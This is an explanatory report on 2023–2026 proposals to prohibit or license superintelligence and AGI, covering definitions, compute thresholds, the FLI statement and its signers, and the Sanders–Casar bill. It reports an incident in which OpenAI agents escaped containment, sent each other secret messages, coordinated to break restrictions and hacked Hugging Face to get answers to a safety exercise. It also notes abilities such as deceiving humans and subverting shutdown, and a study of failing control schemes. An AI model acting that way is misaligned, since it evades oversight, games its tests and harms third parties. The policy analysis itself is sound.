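# Proposals to prohibit or license the development of superintelligence and AGI

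## What do the proposals ask for, and what do the terms mean?

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, lawmakers and some AI companies have argued that governments, and not AI developers alone, should decide whether anyone may build the most capable AI systems. Some want a law against building them. Others would let a developer build them once a public authority has approved, much as a firm needs permission to run a nuclear plant or sell a new medicine. In September 2026, lawmakers in the US Congress and the British Parliament put forward bills to ban "superintelligence". Neither looked likely to pass at the time. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave the American bill little chance, and the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that bills of the British type, which individual members introduce without government backing,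 very rarely become law.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that performs at about human level across most cognitive tasks, but people disagree on a more exact definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Stronger models have since appeared, so these scores are out of date, but they show that a system's abilities can be very uneven even as its average rises.

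Other researchers instead measure how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar skill, or how much paid work it can take over. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held under the family based on task performance and failed under three others. It could not be judged under the economic family because there was too little evidence about AI replacing workers. A single author chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts carry limited weight. But even if some of them are wrong, people who measure different things will not come to agree merely because the models improve.

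Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition closely follows the wording of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the October 2025 call for a prohibition by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Some people use the word more loosely. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), President Trump said in September 2026 that he would use it for AI in general, because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

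The two bills depart from the usual meaning of superintelligence in different ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the American bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Press reports on the day mentioned only systems that exceed it. The word "match" is important because most writers call a system that only matches human performance AGI. The British bill instead covers systems that can seriously damage national security because they can neutralise or get round the human authorities. This test might include a system skilled only at breaking into government networks but exclude a harmless one that is brilliant at mathematics.

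Such vagueness matters more in a criminal law than in ordinary conversation, because an engineer has to know before starting work whether the work is legal. Under the American bill, a person who breaks the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the firm. The industry's own use of the term "AGI" can be looser than a law would allow. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether the company was formally declaring that it had reached AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). A court could not use that description, because it would need a test that two expert witnesses could apply to the same system with the same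 result.

Some lawmakers avoid the problem by basing rules on the number of calculations used to train a model. During training, a developer runs the model over huge quantities of data and adjusts its internal numbers after each step. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a ban applies.

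"Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but it can also be defined in law by training compute. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers any broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train (Mayer Brown, 2025). Developers of such models have legal duties but don't need the state's permission to train them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants AI development halted, proposes a ban with a much lower threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) would forbid training above 10^24 operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10^24, would have broken that rule.

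Compute thresholds are attractive because a company can calculate its compute use in advance and an inspector can check the figure against the chips. But the figure is a weak indicator of what the finished model can do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms and data make models trained with a given amount of compute more capable every year, so a fixed threshold allows increasingly capable systems. To address this, California has its Department of Technology review the definitions annually, according to the National Law Review.

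### Three families of proposal

A *prohibition* is a law that forbids building or running a class of AI system, either permanently or until a stated condition (the *lifting condition*) is met. A *pause* is similar but short, and ends on a set date or at an event such as the adoption of safety rules. *Licensing* makes an activity illegal unless a public authority has approved it first. The remaining proposals borrow from medical device regulation. A provider declares an *intended purpose* for a product, and the regulator judges whether the product is safe for that purpose. This approach suits *well-scoped* systems, which are built for a defined task and setting and can therefore be tested for that use.

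The families of proposals differ on which stage of an AI system's life the rule covers (research, training, release or use), how long the rule lasts, who has to prove what, and what happens to existing models.

| | Prohibition | Licensing | Approval for a stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage regulated | Training, and in stricter versions research and use | Training, release or both | Mainly release and use |
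| Duration | Permanent, or until the lifting condition is met | Standing rule; a single license can expire or be withdrawn | Standing rule; a new purpose needs a new approval |
| Burden of proof | Prosecutors must show a breach; whoever wants the ban lifted must show that the condition is met | The developer must show that the model is safe enough before going ahead | The provider must show that the product is safe for its declared use |
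| Existing models | Usually stay in use if they fall below the line | Exempt, or given a deadline to apply | May stay on sale only for approved purposes |

The burden of proof matters a great deal here because nobody yet has a reliable way of showing that a very capable system is safe. Under a prohibition with a demanding lifting condition, such as the broad scientific consensus and public support that the October 2025 statement requires, the ban stays in force while doubt remains. Under licensing, the outcome depends on the regulator's standard of proof. A regulator who insists on proof beyond reasonable doubt may refuse every application, which would make the license a ban in practice, while one who accepts a developer's own test results may refuse almost none.

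Actual proposals combine these families. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently, pause other advanced development until a new federal department has written rules, and then require that department's approval before release. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. They want people to keep the AI they already use, whereas Sanders and Casar's bill would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from existing systems and the destruction of any superintelligence.

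### One company under each rule

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells a general-purpose chatbot that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and plans a successor that would take ten times as much, 5 × 10^26.

Under the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, Larkfield would have to stop the project, because the successor is 500 times above the compute limit. It could not apply for an exemption and would have to wait until governments agree that the danger has passed. It could keep running the existing chatbot, but only in a monitored facility, since the plan forbids anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a high-end AI chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) anywhere else. Some of its researchers would also have to drop their work, because better training methods could produce the forbidden ability without exceeding the compute limit.

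The American bill's ban depends on what a model can do, which is harder for Larkfield to judge than a numerical limit. Before spending the money, its staff must predict whether the finished model would match people across "a broad range" of tasks, and developers are often surprised by what a new model can do. In practice, the bill's pause would probably stop Larkfield first, since it could not proceed with an advanced model until the rules existed.

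Under licensing, Larkfield first applies for permission. Its application might describe the model's planned size, the tests it will run during training, the results that would make it stop, and its precautions against theft of the model. The authority can agree, refuse or attach conditions, and might require a second approval before release. If Larkfield starts before it has approval, it commits an offence, even if the model turns out to be harmless. No such formal license existed in the United States or Europe when GPT-6 Astra came out. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American review before release was voluntary and that Europe had no pre-release check.

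Approval by purpose would start with the product, so the regulator would ask what the successor is for and might never consider the model's size. "Answering whatever the user types" would be an honest reply, but it is too vague to test. Larkfield could instead submit one product that drafts hospital discharge letters and another that checks leases, with evidence for each. Unless the law also covered training, it might still train the large model behind them without approval. People who fear misuse or error in a hospital may find that acceptable, but it would not address the main concern of those who think a sufficiently capable model is dangerous while still inside the laboratory.

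### The two appeals of 2023

The idea reached a wide public on March 22, 2023, with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). This open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key actors. Meanwhile, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make systems that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium. The precedents it listed were human cloning, germline modification, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

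No major laboratory announced a pause, no government imposed one, and developers went on to train larger models. In October 2023 the institute called for regulation in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a joint letter with the youth organisation Encode Justice. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress legislates on AI's dangers. The bill's findings quote the original letter's call for a six-month pause.

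The other appeal, published on May 30, 2023, was a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. The statement did not mention a pause, license or ban, which helps explain why people building these systems could sign it. The Center for AI Safety later said the statement was meant to establish a consensus about the risk, while the March letter had sought a specific policy on a clear timetable.

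In autumn 2023, Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and President Biden ordered developers to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations. Neither the summit nor the order required anyone to obtain permission to develop AI, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

In 2023 a ban on human-level AI would have covered no product on sale. By September 2026 that was debatable. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, reports that GPT-6 Astra could work on its own for days at tasks spanning several occupations and produced mathematical proofs that a computer could check. It also reports that Astra can handle tasks of about 12 hours if it needs to succeed only half the time, but tasks of only 70 minutes if it must succeed 80% of the time. A statute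 would therefore have to specify how reliable a system must be to "match" a human worker. Control had also become a present concern. Sanders announced the plan for a ban on the day of Astra's release and pointed to a recent incident, recounted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to their assignment.

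## What did the October 2025 statement say, and who signed it?

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025, two and a half years after its letter asking for a pause. The institute's president is Max Tegmark, a professor and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and its executive director is Anthony Aguirre. According to TIME, the organisers began a new campaign because they thought superintelligence might be only one or two years away.

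### The text

The statement is 30 words long. Its signers "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and set two conditions for lifting it. The first is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in". In a short preamble, the Future of Life Institute says that AI tools may greatly improve health and prosperity, but that many leading companies also intend to build superintelligence within a decade. It then lists concerns about that goal, from the loss of jobs, freedoms and control to national security threats and even human extinction.

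The six-month pause in the 2023 letter would have interrupted work already under way. The new demand covers only superintelligence, which did not yet exist, so companies could have kept training and selling other models after a ban took effect. The ban would therefore restrict companies less at first, but possibly far more later, because it has no end date and only governments could impose it. The 2023 letter also set a clear limit by naming an existing model, GPT-4. Since developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, a cautious government enforcing the new demand would have to stop them some way short of superintelligence.

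Some supporters wanted a lower limit anyway. One signer argued in an online discussion that anyone who had built AGI could turn it into superintelligence just by adding hardware to run it faster or to run many copies.

Signers also disagreed about whether they were asking for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Mary-Anne Williams, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, described it in Asia Times as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The wording fits Williams's reading better, because the prohibition would come first and last until both conditions were met. Even then, nothing in the text obliges a government to lift it.

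### How many people signed

TIME counted more than 700 signers at the launch, and the total passed 15,000 the same day. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported almost 65,000 by the end of October. On July 26, 2026, the statement's website showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. On these figures, about nine in ten signers joined in the first ten days.

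A different page on the Future of Life Institute's site listed 134,015 signatures in June 2026, nearly twice as many. The lower figure is safer to use because it is more recent and comes from the site where people sign. The institute checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the signer or found a public declaration. The total is weak evidence of what the public thinks because the signers are self-selected, and the names are more informative.

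### Who signed

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were the most prominent AI scientists on the list. Five Nobel laureates signed before the launch, and eight had signed by the end of October. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release for the launch (now dated later on its website), names four of the first five besides Hinton: the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize.

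The former security officials included Mike Mullen, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Bush and Obama, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed, along with several British and European parliamentarians and seven former members of Congress from both parties. Signatories from the American right included Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, interpreted their presence as an attempt by the organisers to reach Trump's supporters while White House staff wanted fewer limits on AI.

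The religious signers included Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. The business signers included Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, and Richard Branson of Virgin. Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan, signed and got much of the press attention. The actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the musicians will.i.am and Kate Bush, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed.

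The signers include two people from China. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Peng Zhang is the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that builds large models. Their signatures show that some influential people in China share the concern, which matters because opponents of a ban often argue that Chinese developers would carry on regardless. The signatures do not commit the Chinese government, or even Zhipu, to anything.

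A few employees of the American laboratories also signed. At the launch, the signatories included one current OpenAI employee, the researcher Leo Gao. By the end of the month, they also included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

These people had very different reasons for signing. Tegmark described some of them in a November 2025 debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to the transcript Shapira published, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark said that Mullen saw loss of control over AI as a national security threat, whoever or whatever ended up in charge. He also said that Bannon feared American workers would come to depend on handouts, and that some faith leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity and objected to what they saw as technologists trying to build a god.

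### Who did not sign

Futurism's *Steves Unite* noted that the signatories did not include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, Elon Musk of xAI or David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI. Altman and Amodei had signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023. Musk had signed that year's pause letter while quietly founding his own AI company.

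Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the heads of all the major American developers without expecting any of them to sign. He said he sympathised with them, because each felt unable to stop while competitors kept going. They also had a more direct reason not to sign. Altman, for example, would have been asking governments to outlaw OpenAI's declared goal. He had called OpenAI a "superintelligence research company", and had said in September 2025 that superintelligence could arrive within five years, according to Space Daily.

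The White House was unsympathetic. Sriram Krishnan, another of its AI advisers, called the statement a "Stop AI" letter, although the preamble praises AI tools and the demand covers only superintelligence. Tegmark claimed in the debate that even Sacks found the prospect of losing control to machines dystopian. If so, Sacks disagreed with the signers about what governments should do, or about how likely the danger is.

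### Why the text names no mechanism

The statement does not specify who would impose the ban, how to detect violations or how to punish them. TIME reported that the organisers deliberately kept the text minimal to attract as wide a range of signers as possible. Each added detail would have driven some signers away, since a socialist and a libertarian who both fear superintelligence may want different agencies to deal with it.

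Tegmark also defended the omission as the normal order of events in politics, citing the law against child pornography. People first broadly agreed that there should be some kind of ban, which gave experts and legislators a reason to settle details such as the age at which someone stops being a child. By this reasoning, the statement's purpose was to create what the preamble calls "common knowledge", where people who oppose a race to superintelligence learn that many others do too, and that those others also know they are not alone. Aguirre told TIME that people already held these beliefs but did not feel free to voice them. Tegmark hoped that the race would become shameful enough for the US government to step in.

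The drawback of this approach is that legislators cannot assume that someone who signed would support any particular bill. Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast about AI, signed and then explained the decision in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Labenz opposes a rush to superintelligence, particularly one in which AI systems improve themselves. But he dislikes the idea of an AI regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and would accept one only if nothing better were possible. Tegmark proposed that very model in the debate.

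### The condition of scientific consensus

A government that copied the first condition into law would have to decide which scientists count, how large a majority makes a "broad consensus", and who measures it. It could survey AI researchers, ask national academies, or help set up an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Which method it chose could affect whether it found a consensus. Many of the people who know the strongest models best work for the companies that sell them, so a panel would have to either do without their expertise or give a say to people who stand to profit. In the debate, Tegmark wanted independent experts with no financial interest to compare a system's benefits with its harms, as they do for a new medicine.

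It is also unclear what the scientists would have to agree on. Bengio said in the press release that researchers must learn to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", including when someone misuses them. Hardly any useful technology would pass that test if a regulator took it literally. Tegmark asked only that the harms be small enough to accept, and said he would be happy to start by requiring just that a company make a good quantitative case, before launch, that its system will not overthrow the US government. Many systems might pass Tegmark's test, so a ban based on it could last only a few years, while one based on Bengio's could be permanent.

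The word "will" also makes the required consensus harder to reach. In March 2026 the institute joined unions, Christian groups and other campaigners in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its text, which appears on the petition page *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats both conditions but requires a consensus that superintelligence "can" be developed safely. Researchers might establish that with a method that works in the laboratory. To say that it "will" be developed safely, they would also have to predict how companies will behave under competition and how well inspectors will do their job, and AI scientists have no special expertise in either.

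Ball's main objection was that the ban would prevent the research needed to end it. He argued that someone has to build a superintelligence, or at least large parts of it, and study it in a confined setting to find out whether it is safe. An exception for one approved group would allow this research, but in his view it would also give that group a monopoly over an extremely powerful technology, perhaps as part of a worldwide cartel of governments, which could itself be dangerous. Ball wrote on X that he would have kept quiet if the signers had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement. He supposed that the drafters had added the conditions for lifting the ban to win over people like Ball.

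Tegmark's comparison with nuclear power gives a partial answer. He said that before a company may start building a reactor, it must calculate that the reactor would melt down less than once in 10,000 years. Researchers can also make some calculations about superintelligence in advance. Tegmark and three MIT students studied a popular plan for controlling it, in which people use trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones, step by step. Even in their most optimistic scenario, control failed 92% of the time. They did not need a superintelligence to get that result, and the proposed ban would still allow researchers to experiment on weaker models.

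But it is easier to show on paper that a plan fails than that it works. Reactor engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves break, but nobody has such records for a kind of AI that does not exist. Scientists reached a broad consensus on the human causes of global warming, but they could observe the climate. Ball is probably right that somebody would eventually have to test systems close to the forbidden level, and the statement does not indicate who could legally do so.

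### The condition of public buy-in

The statement also doesn't specify whose buy-in the second condition requires, although a superintelligence built in California would affect people in Kenya and Japan too. It doesn't define buy-in either, which could mean a majority in opinion polls, a referendum or a vote in a legislature. In an American poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until it was safe and controllable, or none ever. Such figures can change quickly after a disaster, a medical breakthrough or an expensive advertising campaign. Kokotajlo recalled hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" so that people would let it go ahead.

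Better safety evidence might also not persuade people. Moore called creating superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous, and Harari also called it unnecessary. Bannon's fear about workers would apply even to a perfectly obedient system, since it could do their jobs. If enough of the public shared these objections, the ban would in effect be permanent, even with conditions for lifting it.

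Ball worried that a board of union representatives and other interested parties, asked whether a new frontier model might eliminate jobs or do some other harm, could block a safe and useful product. He would be less concerned if the Supreme Court voted on each model and had to decide only whether it was likely to take over the world. Tegmark agreed that the signers had many different concerns, but answered that whether to have safety standards and what to put in them are separate questions. That is a fair reply about a regulator, because a legislature can narrow what it considers. It does not work for public buy-in, because citizens may withhold their consent for any reason. Many signers would see this as an advantage of requiring public buy-in. Aguirre complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether it wanted superintelligence, and Bengio said the public needs a much stronger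 say.

Public buy-in is the easier of the two conditions to imagine being met, since opinion can change within months. A government could also get a clear answer on it by holding a vote, which would not settle the scientific question.

### Other criticisms, and the replies

Critics complained most about the term "superintelligence", which the organisers themselves defined inconsistently on launch day. The preamble described it as outperforming people on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release required only "most". TIME reported the organisers' definition as a system that surpasses people on all *useful* tasks. A model that excels at nearly everything but cannot form lasting memories might meet the press release's definition but not the preamble's.

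Ball argued that any legal definition would forbid things people want. He described a system that has solved the great open problems of mathematics, speeds up science, and writes code and reasons about law better than any human. Such a system might well count as superintelligent, yet Ball expected one by about 2030 without the dangers that Tegmark fears. Ten months before GPT-6 Astra came out, he predicted that in practice a government would allow GPT-6 and then decide that GPT-7 was too frightening.

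Tegmark replied that a law need not define superintelligence. Lawmakers could list the harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists to make biological weapons, and leave each company to prove that its system will not cause them. He compared this with thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said a regulator should make companies test for every side effect rather than ban "medicines that cause missing limbs", because the next drug might damage the kidneys instead. Tegmark wrongly placed the disaster in the United States, where the FDA had refused to approve the drug. Most of the affected children were born elsewhere, which makes his case for prior approval stronger.

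But this defence changes the proposal. Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system, and Tegmark agreed. A licensed company could go ahead based on its own evidence, whereas the statement would make every company wait until scientists and the public were persuaded. Ball said at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself.

Others thought a ban would not work. Alvy (2025), in *Una declaración sobre la superinteligencia en tono «pasivo-agresivo» firmada por Steve Wozniak* on the Spanish blog Microsiervos, compared it to banning rain in Galicia, one of the wettest parts of Spain. Ball doubted that governments would cooperate closely enough to enforce a ban. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, the blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus is useful because it motivates people to work out specific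 policies. This justifies publishing a statement without a plan, but it is not evidence that a workable plan exists. Labenz, on the signers' side, admitted that turning the demand into good policy would be hard, and that a country which imposed a real ban alone would run competitive risks.

Another complaint is that talk of superintelligence distracts from the damage AI already does. Futurism listed disrupted schooling, misinformation, fake pornography made without the subject's consent, and mental health crises among chatbot users. Williams answered that governments had spent years on problems such as biased algorithms, privacy and lost jobs. She called these important, but said that rules about particular uses do nothing about companies whose declared aim is superintelligence. The two concerns can also go together, as when Gordon-Levitt signed and complained about chatbots that "groom our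 kids" and AI built to serve advertisements.

O'Brien suggested that such warnings might help the companies, which already exaggerate what their products can do. He cited an OpenAI researcher's recent claim that ChatGPT had solved open mathematical problems, when it had only found solutions already online. Tegmark agreed that there was a lot of hype and that investors should be careful, but said that AI had still advanced faster over four years than most people had predicted. Within a year, however, GPT-6 Astra was producing real proofs.

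## What would the ban proposed in the US Congress forbid?

The October 2025 statement left the details of a prohibition to legislators. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. They unveiled the bill itself, S. 5493 in the Senate, on September 23. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

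The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause other advanced work, and ban any AI system that has at least one of six abilities that could lead to superintelligence. This last rule would affect far more systems than the ban in the bill's title, because some AI already in use seems to have several of these abilities.

### The definition of superintelligence

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system would count as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

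The sponsors' summary of September 3 set a lower threshold. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, which would have banned AGI too. Stan's account of the text mentions only systems that exceed human performance. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story (Cappelletti, 2026), also mentions only those systems. The sponsors appear to have dropped "match" in the 20 days between the summary and the text.

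Even the higher bar is lower than the usual meaning of superintelligence, which requires a wide lead over humans at nearly every task. Under the bill, narrowly outperforming humans at 51 tasks out of 100 might be enough. Somebody would have to choose the tasks, and a list of exam questions would give a different result from a list of everyday office work. The result would also depend on whether the comparison is with an average adult or an expert in each field.

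The test about disempowering humanity could cover a system with narrower skills. In their September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar counted "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as a form of disempowerment. Nobody can safely test for this ability directly, so a regulator would have to infer it from smaller exercises, such as breaking into a simulated network or persuading people to act against their interests. "Undermining" is also a vague term for a criminal law, if the final text kept it.

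### The six precursor abilities

The bill also restricts what it calls a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". A regulator can be sure that a system beats people at most tasks only after someone has built it, and the sponsors think that would be too late. Del Schlangen reported in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026 that the text defines a precursor characteristic as any that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one, and would count use solely within a company as deployment.

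The list begins with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. It also includes hacking into computers, according to Schlangen. Roll Call named three more: giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (making it easier than it would be without AI), deceiving humans, and modifying an AI's own functions. The remaining one is probably the ability to resist being switched off. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the release that Sanders's office issued on September 3, gives "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of a dangerous ability that the bill would ban.

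Accounts differ on how strictly the bill would treat AI systems that can change their own functions. Stan wrote that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats this ability as a warning sign to watch for, which suggests monitoring. But Casar described the provision to reporters as a ban, and the wording Schlangen quoted supports that.

The words "possess" and "fund" extend the rule well beyond AI laboratories. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a person who keeps a copy on a home computer possesses that model. An investor who buys shares in a laboratory arguably funds its models. The sponsors may want this breadth, since a ban that covered only developers would let people keep using a dangerous model after its maker had stopped work. It also means that the wording of the six abilities could affect millions of people.

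### The pause, the department and approval

The pause would cover "advanced AI systems", which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10^25 operations or more. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's law, but two and a half times the amount used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Some early reactions exaggerated the scope of the pause, including a widely viewed post on X on September 3 that said all AI development in the United States would stop.

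The pause would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length is hard to predict because Congress would have to fund the department, the Senate would have to confirm its head, and the department would have to hire specialists whom AI companies pay far more than the government does. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, though one who wanted to help the industry would have a reason to fill them quickly. The bill's supporters might not mind a long pause, but its end would depend on staffing and rule-making, which have little to do with whether AI has become safer.

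The department would be part of the president's cabinet and take advice from a board of AI experts. It would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. A company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The department's rules would require companies to submit a plan before developing a system and to get final approval before releasing it to the public.

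Larkfield, the imaginary company from earlier, would have to delay its successor model. Its existing chatbot took 5 × 10^25 operations, so it also counts as advanced, and Larkfield would need a charter to keep selling it after the pause. But the bill would ban the chatbot even with a charter if it had any of the six forbidden abilities. Unless the department could make exceptions or read the list narrowly, it could approve only systems that were large enough to need a charter but unable to hack, deceive or speed up AI research. There may be few such systems, so the department might grant few charters.

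Sanders had proposed a blunter pause in March 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes a law that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people", as Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* reported. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against AI's dangers. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced it with him. Their reasons went well beyond loss of control. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release from Sanders's office, Ocasio-Cortez cited surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills. The bill's findings, summarised in its *Section by Section* (2026), include a prediction by Anthropic's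 chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A moratorium on construction needs no definition of superintelligence, and an inspector can easily see a building site, but laboratories could keep training stronger models in existing data centers.

### The incident of July 2026

As evidence that companies are losing control of AI, the sponsors cite a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which became public in July 2026. OpenAI's agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own) broke in to look for the answers to a safety exercise. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the agents had found their own way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

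The release quotes three of the messages. In one, an agent expresses excitement at finding a shared message board with other agents on it. Another reads "We should obey collective". The wording is weak evidence of what the agents would have done next, because the sponsors presumably picked the most alarming examples, and models learn to write from human text, which includes much fiction about rebellious machines. The break-in and the delay are much better evidence, because agents got into another company's systems and one of the world's leading laboratories failed to notice for days.

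The release says that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had recently acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies. The sponsors point out that all three companies once promised to stop in such circumstances. Meta said it would "stop development", OpenAI that it would "halt further development", and Anthropic that it would pause or delay its models, if the technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Sanders and Casar present the bill as a way to hold the companies to these promises. This is one of their better arguments, since each company currently decides whether its own condition has been met, and stopping would cost it money.

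The incident supports some parts of the bill more than others. The ban on superintelligence would probably not have applied, because an agent can cheat at an assignment without beating people at most tasks. A rule that only required approval before release would not have helped either, because the agents were still inside OpenAI. The department's power to monitor systems throughout their life might have made a difference, as might the ban on systems that can hack, which covers internal use. But that ban could also have made the safety exercise illegal, because a company can't test whether its agents can break out without possessing agents that might be able to, which the bill would forbid. Dean Ball raised a similar problem about the October 2025 statement.

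### Would the bill outlaw a current model?

GPT-6 Astra, a leading model when Sanders and Casar announced the bill, is a good test case. People could disagree about whether it beats humans in most domains, because it can produce new mathematical proofs but is less dependable than a competent employee on long projects. A prosecutor might win a case based on short, difficult problems but would probably lose one based on whole jobs. No public evidence shows that Astra could carry out a plan to disempower humanity.

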